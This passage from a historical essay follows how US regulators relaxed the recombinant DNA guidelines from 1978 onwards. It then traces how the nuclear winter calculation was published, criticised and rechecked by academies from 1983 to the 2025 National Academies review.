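A calculation was enough to address one other fear. Newspapers had suggested that escaped bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might colonise people and upset their hormones. Participants at a workshop in April 1980 assumed that such bacteria had replaced all the normal *E. coli* in somebody's gut, that 30% of the protein they made was a precursor of insulin, and that the body absorbed all of it. Even then, the person would gain 0.6 units of insulin a day, on top of the 25 to 30 that a body normally makes. The physicists who studied atmospheric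 ignition in 1946 had also exaggerated the danger to see whether it was still small. This method did not work as well for interferon, a protein used experimentally against cancer. The bacteria might release as much as the largest daily dose that patients then received, and nobody knew what long exposure would do.

### How the NIH loosened its rules

The first big revision took about a year and a half. The advisory committee drafted changes in the spring of 1977, and the NIH published them for comment that September. A second version, in July 1978, filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register* and drew 170 responses. The final text came out on 22 December 1978. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes the process in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

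| Revision | Main changes | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and none required for the least worrying | Falmouth on K-12, Ascot on viruses, a separate workshop on plant diseases |
| January 1980 | Lowest containment for most work with K-12 | Growing knowledge of molecular genetics, and the NIH's risk experiments |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review where the guidelines already set a containment level, about 97% of permitted experiments | The same |
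| To August 1982 | More exemptions and fewer prior approvals | The same |

The table simplifies the last three rows, because Talbot credits the risk experiments with only part of the scientific support and does not match each experiment to a change. The order of events in the first row matters more, because the NIH relaxed its rules on viral DNA before the polyoma results appeared in *Science*. The NIH based the 1978 revision mainly on the judgment of experts at meetings, and it did not publish a formal plan for assessing risks until 1979.

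According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the 1978 revision also shifted the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Price's argument about catastrophic risks would put the burden on those who wanted to do without them, but his rule is hard to apply here. Although researchers can show that a microbe causes a disease, they can never prove that recombinant DNA won't cause one, so a regulator who required that proof could never relax the rules.

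Several bans remained in 1981. Researchers still needed a special exception to clone the genes for certain toxins or to release engineered organisms into the environment. Prior review had proved useful at least once. An applicant to the advisory committee had failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A committee member who happened to know the species noticed the omission, and the committee turned the application down.

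In Europe, the new molecular biology laboratory in Heidelberg had begun building a high-containment facility while the rules were strict. Relaxing the rules soon made the facility obsolete.

### Whether interests shaped the consensus

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright argues that the rules were relaxed while a good deal of scientific uncertainty remained, partly because biologists wanted to get on with their research and companies wanted to sell the results. She treats the meetings at Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot as a case study in how a technical controversy ends. She argues that the experts concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which was the easiest fear to dispel, and that reassuring summaries of the meetings spread much more widely than the participants' reservations. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) follows the rise and fall of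 the controls in Britain as well as the United States. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) raised the influence of scientists' careers while the dispute was still going on.

The record partly supports her. The full proceedings of the Falmouth meeting appeared in a medical journal in May 1978, eight months after the NIH had published its proposal for looser rules. Talbot wrote in his summary of the meeting that the experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen, but he left out the more guarded conclusion about plasmids. Scientists were also lobbying against bills in Congress that would have regulated the research, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that they circulated favourable reports as soon as they could, some still in draft. None of the 16 bills introduced reached the floor of either house.

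In February 1976, before it had any results, EMBO's advisory committee called the planned American guidelines "the upper limit of stringency necessary". Cassata and de Chadarevian found that the committee designed its polyoma experiment partly to get the rules relaxed. In December 1977, Tooze told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing experiments that Americans could not yet do. The Ascot meeting followed within weeks. Britain's regulatory group, which included laboratory employees and members of the public, received no official invitation to it.

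The people who ran the tests and organised the meetings wanted a particular answer, and the NIH acted on that answer quickly. This is a good reason to distrust the summaries but a weaker one to distrust the experiments, since a researcher's ambitions don't affect whether a hamster develops a tumour. Polyoma was a hard test to pass, and a bad result would have been very difficult to hide.

People with no career at stake had also looked at the question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to experiments at Harvard and MIT that needed the two highest levels of physical containment. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under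 the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. They were endorsing the strict 1976 guidelines, not the later relaxation.

The usual defence of the consensus is that experience has proved it right. The National Library of Medicine takes this view, and Talbot wrote as early as 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. Such a record puts a rough upper limit on the risk. If *n* independent trials produce no accident, one can be 95% confident that the chance of an accident per trial is below about 3/*n*. Three million clones without an accident would therefore put the average chance of an accident below about one in a million per clone.

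That is strong evidence that ordinary cloning does not often go badly wrong, but weak evidence about one-in-a-billion disasters or the experiments that the guidelines prohibited, which nobody had done. Researchers could also count only the accidents they noticed. An epidemic would have been obvious, but the guidelines let each institution decide whether to monitor its workers' health, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1981 that comprehensive information on harm to workers would not be available.

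## How the nuclear winter calculation was published and attacked in the journals

Scientists could not test the climate effects of a nuclear war by experiment, the way biologists could test a weakened bacterium by feeding it to a mouse. They could study volcanoes and forest fires, but they had to calculate the rest. When the National Academy of Sciences first looked into the question, in 1975, its committee overlooked the effect of smoke from fires, which later caused the most alarm.

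### What the Academy missed in 1975

The National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* began with a request from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in April 1974, as the agency recalled in its booklet *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (Atomic Archive). The committee assumed a war of 10,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT) and asked what would happen in countries far from the fighting.

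The committee's main climate concern was dust. The agency's booklet estimated that if half the weapons exploded at ground level, they would tear up about 25 billion cubic metres of rock and soil, roughly twice what Krakatoa blasted loose in 1883. Large eruptions seemed to have cooled the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two, so the committee concluded that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability", though it could not rule out something more dramatic. The historian Spencer Weart quotes both judgments in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022).

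Philip Handler, the Academy's president, wrote in a letter accompanying the report that much of the planet would appear to have recovered within about 25 years, "if all relevant factors have indeed been adequately considered". He took this to mean that humanity would survive. The Federation of American Scientists, a group active in arms control, replied that this proved little, because "a single scientist, tomorrow or next year, may suggest a mechanism" that would show the Academy to be flatly wrong. Stockton reported both statements for the Associated Press in *Mankind would survive nuclear war*. Analysts working for Congress took the same report to mean that irreversible damage was possible and that nobody could estimate its size or probability, as they wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979).

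It took seven years to show that the Federation was right. Ord and colleagues would say that the committee assumed its list of causes was complete when it estimated the danger.

### How Crutzen and Birks came to smoke

The missing cause was found because an academy's journal commissioned an article. In the early 1980s, as the peace movement was growing again, the editors of *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, planned a special issue on nuclear war. They asked the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere, according to *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988), a social scientist's study of the controversy. All the contributors worked from the same hypothetical war, beginning in June 1985 and using 14,741 warheads with a total yield of 5,742 megatons.

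Crutzen and his American colleague John Birks expected to write about ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Their computer models showed no significant loss, because the superpowers had been replacing their largest bombs with more numerous smaller ones, whose fireballs would not carry ozone-destroying gases as high. But Crutzen had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil, and the two men began to wonder about the fires a nuclear war would start. *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (Crutzen and Birks, 1982) estimated that smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred.

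The width of that range shows how rough the calculation was. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that it did not include an estimate of how far temperatures would fall.

### From a war to a temperature

Five American scientists took that step. Richard Turco studied the effects of nuclear weapons at a research company in Los Angeles. Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. Carl Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell and the presenter of the television series *Cosmos*. Other scientists soon called the group TTAPS, after its members' initials.

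Some of the methods used in the nuclear winter calculation came from studying Mars. In 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 found the planet covered by a dust storm that warmed the upper air and chilled the ground. Sagan, Pollack and Toon later calculated how much volcanic dust should cool the Earth, and their results, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This was a real test of the method, but on dust, which mostly scatters sunlight, rather than on soot, which absorbs it.

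Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science*, ran several dozen imaginary wars through a chain of calculations. The libertarian magazine Reason was hostile to the conclusions but set out the method clearly in Reason's *Nuclear Winter*:

1. **The war.** In the main or "baseline" case, 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons. A fifth of the yield fell on urban or industrial targets, and most of the rest exploded at ground level on military ones.
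2. **The smoke.** The authors multiplied the area set alight by the flammable material on each unit of area, the fraction of it that burned, and the fraction of the burned material that became smoke. The baseline war produced 225 million tons.
3. **The cloud.** They assumed that smoke and dust covered the Northern Hemisphere evenly from the first moment.
4. **The light.** They calculated how much sunlight the cloud would absorb.
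5. **The temperature.** They used a one-dimensional climate model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air in which conditions vary only with height. Smoke high in the column absorbed sunlight, while the ground went on losing heat to space.

The fourth step depends on a quantity called optical depth, written τ, which measures how much absorbing material lies in the light's path:

transmission = exp(−τ)

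τ = absorption per gram × grams per square metre

The baseline's 225 million tons of smoke is about 2.25 × 10¹⁴ grams, and the Northern Hemisphere has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Spread evenly, the smoke comes to 0.88 grams above each square metre, less than the weight of a paper clip. If each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of about 3 square metres, a round figure assumed here, the absorption optical depth τ is about 2.65. The fraction of light that gets through when the sun is overhead is then exp(−2.65), or 7%. Light from a lower sun passes through more smoke, so the average would be darker still. The published figure was "a few percent" of normal light.

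In the baseline case, land temperatures fell to about −23°C after three weeks and rose above freezing only after three months. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, land could cool to between −15°C and −25°C.

The model's most surprising result was two months below freezing after a war of just 100 megatons, in which 1,000 explosions burned only cities. Burning cities supplied most of the smoke that mattered, and the baseline war had only about twice as many explosions over cities, despite having 50 times the yield. According to Reason, the model also used twice as much combustible material for the smaller war. Martin adds that many people misread this case as 100 bombs on 100 cities. He thinks any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

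### What happened in 1983, and in what order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22–26 April | Almost 100 scientists discuss the findings at a private meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| 30 October | Sagan describes them in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement |
| 31 October–1 November | Sagan and others present them at a public conference in Washington, with a television link to scientists in Moscow |
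| 23 December | *Science* publishes the TTAPS paper, with a second paper on the biological effects |

The conference organisers planned the publicity. They hired a public relations firm in April, and its chairman later put the cost of the campaign at $100,000. *Parade* went to more than 10 million Americans. Sagan told his Washington audience on Halloween that he wished his news were "only a ghost story", Fellman recalled in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

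Sagan had done little of the science. According to his biographers, cited in Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, his colleagues needed his fame and influence. The director of Ames feared antagonising the Reagan administration and dropped his objections to the work only after Sagan intervened.

In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Sagan told readers that more than 100 scientists had carefully examined the results and that the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon". He admitted that the study might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder. He also wrote that the threshold for a nuclear winter was "very low", a claim that rested heavily on the 100-megaton case. He then argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), published in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, that the superpowers should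 cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size. In a footnote he cited the *Science* paper as "in press".

### Did publicity come before review?

In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained in *Nature* that the nuclear winter results had appeared in popular literature before peer review. The same year, Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, claimed in *The National Interest*, and then in the *Wall Street Journal*, that the authors had sidestepped peer review.

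The authors replied in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that their work had been properly reviewed and that other studies had since confirmed it. Much of their response was about Seitz. In a separate letter, Turco called him a "stock investment consultant" who had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin checked and found that Seitz had been the principal author of such a work.

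Specialists saw the nuclear winter calculation before the public did, and their comments changed it, so the authors had the better case on that narrow point. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, told Martin that the draft had a baseline war of 10,000 megatons. Reviewers found a serious mistake, a twofold error in the density of the smoke. The authors corrected it and halved the size of the baseline war, and because the two changes cancelled out, the main result stayed the same.

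A private meeting is still a poor substitute for a journal. Its organisers choose who attends, and no independent editor can insist on changes or refuse the paper. Outsiders also find it hard to learn what the critics said. Seitz reported, on the word of the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, that a Soviet scientist had ridiculed the models in Cambridge. The authors answered that the transcript contained no such remark and that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". In a memo soon afterwards, Tsipis wrote that a Soviet scientist had in fact objected to how the models treated the atmosphere, during a discussion of the one-dimensional version. Tsipis thought Seitz had wrongly applied the remark to three-dimensional models as well. He had agreed with Sagan to deny only that, but the published reply denied the whole account.

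The more serious problem was the delay. For almost eight weeks, millions of people knew the conclusion while most scientists could not read the paper behind it. Anyone who doubted the smoke estimate in November had no way to check it. The signers of the recombinant DNA letter had also gone public without evidence of harm, but they said so and asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, whereas Sagan was asking governments to dismantle most of their nuclear weapons on the basis of a calculation.

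### The technical objections

John Maddox, the editor of *Nature* and a long-standing critic of environmental doomsayers, was sceptical from the start. He published editorials on nuclear winter in January and March 1984. In the second, *Nuclear winter not yet established* (1984), he advised postponing talk of some of the consequences of nuclear war until scientists better understood the underlying assumptions. Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues (1984) answered both editorials in *Nature* with *"Nuclear winter" to be taken seriously*. By contrast, *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter?*, an editorial in another journal, presented the Washington conference's conclusions as unanimous.

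The March issue of *Nature* also contained some of the best early support for the theory. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984) used a three-dimensional model, which can represent winds and the contrast between land and sea. They found that temperatures in the middle of continents could drop well below freezing within days, in any season. However, they began with smoke already in the air at an optical depth of three, enough to block 95% of overhead sunlight, so their results could not show whether a war would produce that much smoke.

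The smoke estimate was the weakest part of the TTAPS calculation. It multiplies four uncertain numbers, so if each were 50% too high, the estimate would be about five times too high. Cresson Kearny of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and officials at the Defense Nuclear Agency thought it might be ten times too high. In the worked example above, a tenth of the smoke would let through 77% of the light instead of 7%.

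Reason also argued that the smoke in the baseline case was no more than the world already emits every year without catastrophe. This argument is much less convincing, because if rain clears ordinary smoke within about a week, as the critics themselves believed, only about a fiftieth of a year's smoke is in the air at any one time.

The critics were right that assuming an even cloud also exaggerated the loss of sunlight. An even cloud would let through 7% of the sunlight. If the same smoke covered only half the hemisphere, at twice the density, that half would receive about 0.5% of its sunlight and the other half all of it, for an average of about 50%. Gaps would matter most in the first weeks, before winds had spread the smoke.

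The one-dimensional model also left out the warmth that winds would carry inland from the oceans. The paper's text acknowledged that the oceans would moderate the cold, but Martin notes that most readers remembered the tables and the abstract, which emphasised the extreme temperatures on land. By 1986 Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, two of the scientists behind the three-dimensional study, thought "nuclear autumn" a better name for the likely effects, though they did not regard this as a rejection of the basic idea.

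The longest argument was about rain. S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, questioned the theory in *Nature* in August 1984, and in January 1985 *Science* printed a letter from him with a reply from the five authors. According to the summary in bleu255's *1985 Science Letter On a "Nuclear Winter", S. Fred Singer*, he argued that thunderstorms and rain would quickly wash out the soot and dust. Edward Teller, who had raised the fear of burning the atmosphere in 1942, made a similar argument based on how quickly water cycles through the air. Sagan had already argued that the smoke might stay up longer than the authors had calculated, because sunlight would heat the smoky upper air while the ground cooled, and warm air above cold air is stable.

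In *Nuclear winter*, a commentary in *Nature*, Emanuel (1986) welcomed a new British model of a smoke plume's first day. The modellers found that sunlight heating the smoke could make the air rise at 20 centimetres a second within 12 hours. At that rate air climbs about 700 metres an hour and its moisture soon condenses, so rain might remove some of the smoke before it spread across a continent. Emanuel was cautious about the result because the model did not directly represent how water droplets and smoke particles interact.

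The TTAPS group never accepted that these objections had refuted the theory. *Climate and Smoke*, which Turco, Toon and colleagues published in *Science* in 1990, argued that the many corrections since 1983 had largely offset one another. By then academies had redone much of the calculation themselves.

### The objections to advocacy

Emanuel's commentary is best remembered for its tone. He wrote that the literature on nuclear winter had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", and hoped the British study would help turn the subject from political advocacy into science. But two of his three main complaints were technical: researchers had not quantified the uncertainty about fires and smoke, and their global models were very approximate. The third was about publicity. A reader could accept all three and still think a severe nuclear winter quite possible.

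Singer also mixed the two kinds of objection. He asked whether predicting a global holocaust would make war less likely, and whether it was ethical to ignore scenarios with milder effects. According to bleu255, his example of a milder scenario was a war fought with explosions in the air instead of on the ground. This was an odd example, because airbursts over cities start the fires.

The second *Science* paper, on biology, by Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 others, contained better evidence of slanted presentation. They based their argument on a 10,000-megaton war, more severe than the TTAPS baseline. Martin found that they applied the land temperatures to the whole globe and listed dangers without mentioning what might reduce them, such as people eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. They raised the possibility of human extinction only in the summary and conclusion, and never explained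 how everyone would die. Martin suggested that people might survive in Tasmania, which has hydroelectric power and sheep. The extinction claim passed peer review although it was the most extreme and least supported claim in either paper.

Martin traces much of the quarrel to disagreement about the burden of proof. The TTAPS scientists and Ehrlich thought their job was to show that the worst cases could happen. Their critics wanted an estimate of the most likely outcome, and expected anyone who predicted a catastrophe to demonstrate it. Sagan partly accepted the critics' standard, conceding at the start of his *Foreign Affairs* article that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. But in *Parade* he had asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was really conservative to assume that things would turn out better than calculated. The two positions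 are compatible only if a warning can justify precautions before it meets the standard for an established finding.

Seitz tried to show that eminent scientists privately despised the theory, and Martin wrote to the people Seitz had quoted. Seitz had quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson as calling the paper atrocious science. Dyson did not believe he had said it but could not prove he hadn't. Victor Weisskopf of MIT did not remember calling the science "terrible", though he thought he might have said "unreliable". He told Martin that nuclear winter is "not yet proved, but is made rather plausible".

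## How academies rechecked nuclear winter, from 1985 to today

Governments often send academies claims of the kind Weisskopf described, plausible but not yet proved. A committee cannot test these claims by experiment, but it can examine each part of the published calculation. It first agrees on one imaginary event, called a baseline, so that everyone is discussing the same case. It then gives each input a plausible range instead of a single value, calculates the result at the high and low ends, and checks which conclusions hold at both.

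In early 1983, months before Sagan's article in *Parade*, the Department of Defense asked the National Research Council for the study that became *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The department paid for it through its Defense Nuclear Agency, where some officials came to think that the TTAPS smoke estimate was ten times too high. The committee's 18 members included two retired vice admirals, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and John Birks, Richard Turco and Brian Toon, who had helped write the papers being checked. Without those three, the committee would have looked more independent but known less about how the calculation worked.

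### A baseline war and a range of smoke

The committee imagined a war in which the United States and the Soviet Union exploded half of their roughly 50,000 weapons. The other half would malfunction, stay in reserve, or be destroyed by enemy attacks and defences. The explosions totalled 6,500 megatons, of which 1,500 fell on urban areas. In the chapter *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*, the members explained that they had chosen neither the "most likely" war nor the worst one. They assumed that neither side would aim at civilians as such, but that many military and economic targets lay in or near the 1,000 largest urban areas of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

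They estimated the smoke from burning cities by multiplying the same four quantities as the TTAPS group:

| Input | Baseline | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 250,000 km², half the urban land of the countries at war | 25–75% of urban land |
| Fuel per square metre | 40 kg | 20–40 kg |
| Fraction burned | 75% | Not varied |
| Smoke per unit of fuel burned, after early rain | 2% | 1–4% |

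The National Research Council estimated that burning cities would produce 150 million tons of smoke at baseline values, about 20 million with every input at its low end, and 450 million with every input at its high end. Forest fires added 30 million tons to the baseline and between zero and 200 million at the extremes. The council therefore put the total at 180 million tons, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 million.

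The committee warned that this was not a statistical range. Nobody knew how likely the true figure was to fall inside it, or whether 180 million was the most probable value. A large overestimate of the smoke would change the conclusion much more than a large underestimate. At the baseline, smoke would absorb about 90% of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. Because light fades exponentially as smoke thickens, a ninth as much smoke would absorb only about 23%. More smoke than the baseline would make the hemisphere only slightly darker, although the darkness would last longer.

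### "A clear possibility"

The committee presented its findings in December 1984. The summary survives with a covering memo from J. B. Knox of the Livermore laboratory, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (1984). Recent three-dimensional models suggested that a summer war could cool the interiors of northern continents by as much as 10 to 25°C, with much less cooling along the coasts. The same war in winter might change northern temperatures very little, though places further south could still cool significantly. The committee declined to say which temperature change was most likely.

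The committee did reach one general conclusion, that there was a "clear possibility" that a major nuclear war would severely affect large parts of the land in the northern temperate zone. This conclusion would fail if one or more of the effects lay near the mild end of its range, or if everyone had overlooked something that would reduce the damage. The members had good reason to add the second condition, because the Academy's 1975 committee had overlooked smoke.

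Some reviewers of the draft advised that the only scientifically valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee published numbers anyway. It argued that working through the quantities was the best way to find out which uncertainties mattered, and that with so many lives at stake it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case. Members also feared that readers would take a report without conclusions as a refutation of nuclear winter. Though not a scientific reason, this was a sensible one, because people rarely see an academy's silence as neutral.

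Frank Press, who chaired the National Research Council, called the report "an interim statement". Knox told colleagues that it could have been better and that he was relieved it was as good as it was. He thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from forests and cities, which the 1984 critics had also considered the weakest part.

### How independent was the second opinion?

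The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, published its international study the next year. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on it for three years, according to a letter from Thomas Malone to *The Scientist*. They wrote in SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* that they looked for a "middle ground" between the mildest and the worst cases.

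The SCOPE scientists assumed a war of about 6,000 megatons. They estimated that 50 to 150 million tons of smoke would remain in the air after early rain, including about 30 million tons of black carbon, the part that absorbs most of the sunlight. Under dense patches of smoke, land in the middle of continents could cool by 20 to 40°C within days. Averaged over the middle latitudes, summer temperatures would fall to those of autumn or early winter. The scientists also worried that the summer monsoon might fail in the tropics. They published a second volume on farming and ecology, which the American committee had been told not to cover.

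In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) compared these two studies with a third, by the Royal Society of Canada. He reported that all three had similar findings and concluded that the theory was much better supported than before. Malone went further and wrote that SCOPE had resolved the scientific issue in 1985.

The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they shared both people and assumptions. Turco co-wrote the 1983 paper, sat on the American committee and co-wrote the SCOPE volume on the atmosphere. Thomas Ackerman and Paul Crutzen, two of his five co-authors on that volume, had also worked on the original calculations. Ord and colleagues pointed out that a second argument adds most when it can fail separately from the first. But the academy studies shared important guesses, including that rain would remove 30 to 50%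 of the smoke almost at once, so an error in that figure would have affected them all. The SCOPE scientists themselves called this assumption a major uncertainty in every assessment.

### What better models changed

Better climate models provided a stronger test, because their results could have contradicted those of the older TTAPS model. Three-dimensional models included the oceans and seasons missing from TTAPS, and by the late 1980s modellers could also simulate how the smoke moved as the sun heated it.

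Oceans and seasons made the cold less extreme. In simulations of a July war, average land temperatures between 30 and 70 degrees north fell by about 5°C with light smoke, 13°C with moderate smoke and 22°C with heavy smoke. In winter they fell by only several degrees. But sunlight warmed the moving smoke, so it rose above the rain, lasted longer and spread into the Southern Hemisphere.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, drew the most quoted conclusion from this work. Thompson and Schneider (1986) argued in *Nuclear winter reappraised* that the global apocalypse described in the first papers had become extremely improbable. The article appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had called for deep cuts in arsenals. They thought the cold was very unlikely to wipe out humanity once the models included warm oceans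 and seasons. They also rejected Sagan's claim that even a small war could cross a threshold and bring on a nuclear winter. In the new models cooling increased gradually with the amount of smoke, so there was no obvious point at which a war became suicidal. Thompson and Schneider still thought that damage to harvests and monsoons could be very serious for countries far from the fighting.

In January 1990 Turco and his four original co-authors published a revision in *Science* that changed almost every input. Cities held less timber than they had supposed, but burning buildings and oil would turn several times as much of their fuel into soot, and early rain would remove only 10 to 25% of it instead of 25 to 50%. They now expected 105 million tons of soot, with a range of 20 to 290 million. That would absorb more light than the smoke in their first paper, yet the new models gave midsummer cooling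 averaging 10 to 20°C in the northern middle latitudes, with local drops of up to 35°C.

*The New York Times* reported this as a retreat, under the headline *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990). The theorists wrote that the predicted effects had changed relatively little. They compared the new figures with average coolings of 10 to 25°C from 1983, after halving the old model's temperature drops over land to allow for the warmth of the oceans. That comparison was legitimate, but they had certainly retreated from the uncorrected figure of −23°C.

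Some new evidence also came from outside the computer models. In September 1987, smoke from forest fires lay for three weeks over the Klamath River valley, near the Oregon-California border. Daytime temperatures fell as much as 20°C below normal, but the nights were no colder than usual. The episode confirmed that thick smoke cools the ground beneath it, which few critics had disputed. It could not show how much smoke a burning city would produce or how high that smoke would rise.

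### The lull, and the return of the question

The fierce debate that Scouras and colleagues describe lasted until the end of the 1980s. Interest faded after the Cold War ended and the superpowers began dismantling weapons. Sagan had warned that burning Kuwait's oil wells could disrupt farming across South Asia, but when Iraqi troops set hundreds of them alight in 1991, the smoke stayed low and cooled only the region around the Gulf. The failed prediction made people more willing to doubt the next one, even though separate oil wells are a poor model of a burning city, whose heat is far more concentrated.

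Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues reopened the question in 2007 by asking what a small nuclear war would do. They imagined India and Pakistan each exploding 50 bombs roughly the size of the one used on Hiroshima. They estimated that the fires would put about 5 million tons of soot into the upper air and cool the planet by more than 1°C for several years. This cooling would be much milder than in the 1983 scenarios, but it could still damage harvests on every continent.

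The group also repeated the calculation for a large war. By then the world's arsenal had shrunk to a third of its 1980s size. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) found that 150 million tons of smoke would still bring a nuclear winter. Their model reached 80 kilometres up and ran for ten simulated years, so it could follow soot rising far into the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather. The soot stayed there much longer than earlier models had suggested.

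| Study | Imagined war | Smoke or soot | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS paper, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 million tons of smoke | Land falls to about −23°C, before allowing for oceans |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 million tons of smoke (20–650) | Up to 10–25°C inland in summer, little in winter |
| SCOPE, 1985 | About 6,000 megatons | 50–150 million tons of smoke, with about 30 of black carbon | 20–40°C under dense patches |
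| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Full-scale war | 105 million tons of soot (20–290) | 10–20°C on average in midsummer |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | Large part of the current arsenal | 150 million tons of smoke | About 7–8°C, averaged over the whole globe for years |

The temperature drops in the last column are not directly comparable. A global average includes the oceans, which cool slowly, so an average drop of 7 or 8°C is more severe than the same drop on a summer's day in Kansas. It is larger than the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. The amounts are not directly comparable either, since most of the smoke in the 1980s figures was not soot and absorbed much less light per ton.

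### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The main dispute since 2007 has been over how high the soot from a regional nuclear war would rise. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay for years. The height therefore determines whether the war would disrupt the climate for about a month or about a decade.

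Robock and Toon's group estimated how much soot the cities would produce and started their climate model with it already in the upper air, without simulating the fires. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the fires, from the fireball through the spread of the fire to the rising plume. They first gave their own climate model the 5 million tons of soot at the height Robock and Toon's group had assumed, and got a similar cooling. Then they used the heights from their fire model. The fires made about 3.7 million tons of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it, and none of these simulations produced a nuclear winter.

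The two groups roughly agree on how much soot the fires would make and what soot in the stratosphere would do to the climate, but they disagree about how the soot would reach the stratosphere.

Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled an unsuitable district, a suburban part of Atlanta with relatively little fuel. The simulated fire never became a firestorm, in which winds blow inward from all sides and feed a single large column of hot air. They also objected that the fire model left out moisture. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, and this heat can carry the smoke several kilometres higher. The Los Alamos team reran the simulation with much more fuel and still found that little soot rose high enough. The denser fire ran short of oxygen in their simulation.

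In 2020 modellers at Livermore found that rain would soon clear the soot if the burning district had little fuel, but that dense fuel would send soot high enough to cool the planet for several years. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 provides some natural evidence for the last part of that ascent. It reached about 12 kilometres, then climbed to about 23 over the next two months as sunlight warmed it. City soot that reached 12 kilometres would probably do the same.

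This is close to the argument about rain that S. Fred Singer had with the TTAPS group in the 1980s. Computers are far better now, but nobody has measured a burning modern city. The Los Alamos work is a good reason to distrust any study that simply assumes that soot reaches the upper air, but it doesn't show that the centres of large Asian cities would burn like an Atlanta suburb.

### What the National Academies said in 2025

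Congress asked the National Academies for a new review in the defence bill for 2021. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that scientists were divided and that the Academies were expected to help. In the first phase, the Academies' committee used classified information to assess how modellers estimate the smoke and dust from nuclear explosions. In the second, it reviewed the unclassified science on everything that would follow, from fires to food prices. The results were published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*.

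The members proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Even the largest is a small fraction of the 25,000 explosions assumed in 1985. Some past studies had modelled the use of whole arsenals. The members thought it more likely that each side would use about half its weapons, as the 1985 committee had assumed. They recommended that modellers get credible estimates from military experts.

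The 2025 committee did no modelling of its own and did not link any of the four wars to an outcome. It accepted that soot in the stratosphere could last for years, cool the land quickly and reduce crop yields. But it did not estimate how much cooling a war with 150 warheads would cause, which is the question on which researchers at Rutgers and Los Alamos disagree.

It was specific about what nobody knows:

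- **Fuel.** Records of old city fires may be a poor guide, since building materials have changed, and researchers have mapped the fuel in cities much less well than the fuel in forests.
- **Height.** Models of plumes can't reliably predict whether soot from a city will reach the stratosphere.
- **Rain.** How much soot would wash out "remains a major unknown", in the committee's near-identical phrase, forty years after the SCOPE scientists made the same point.
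- **Society.** Nobody can predict how people, markets and governments would respond.

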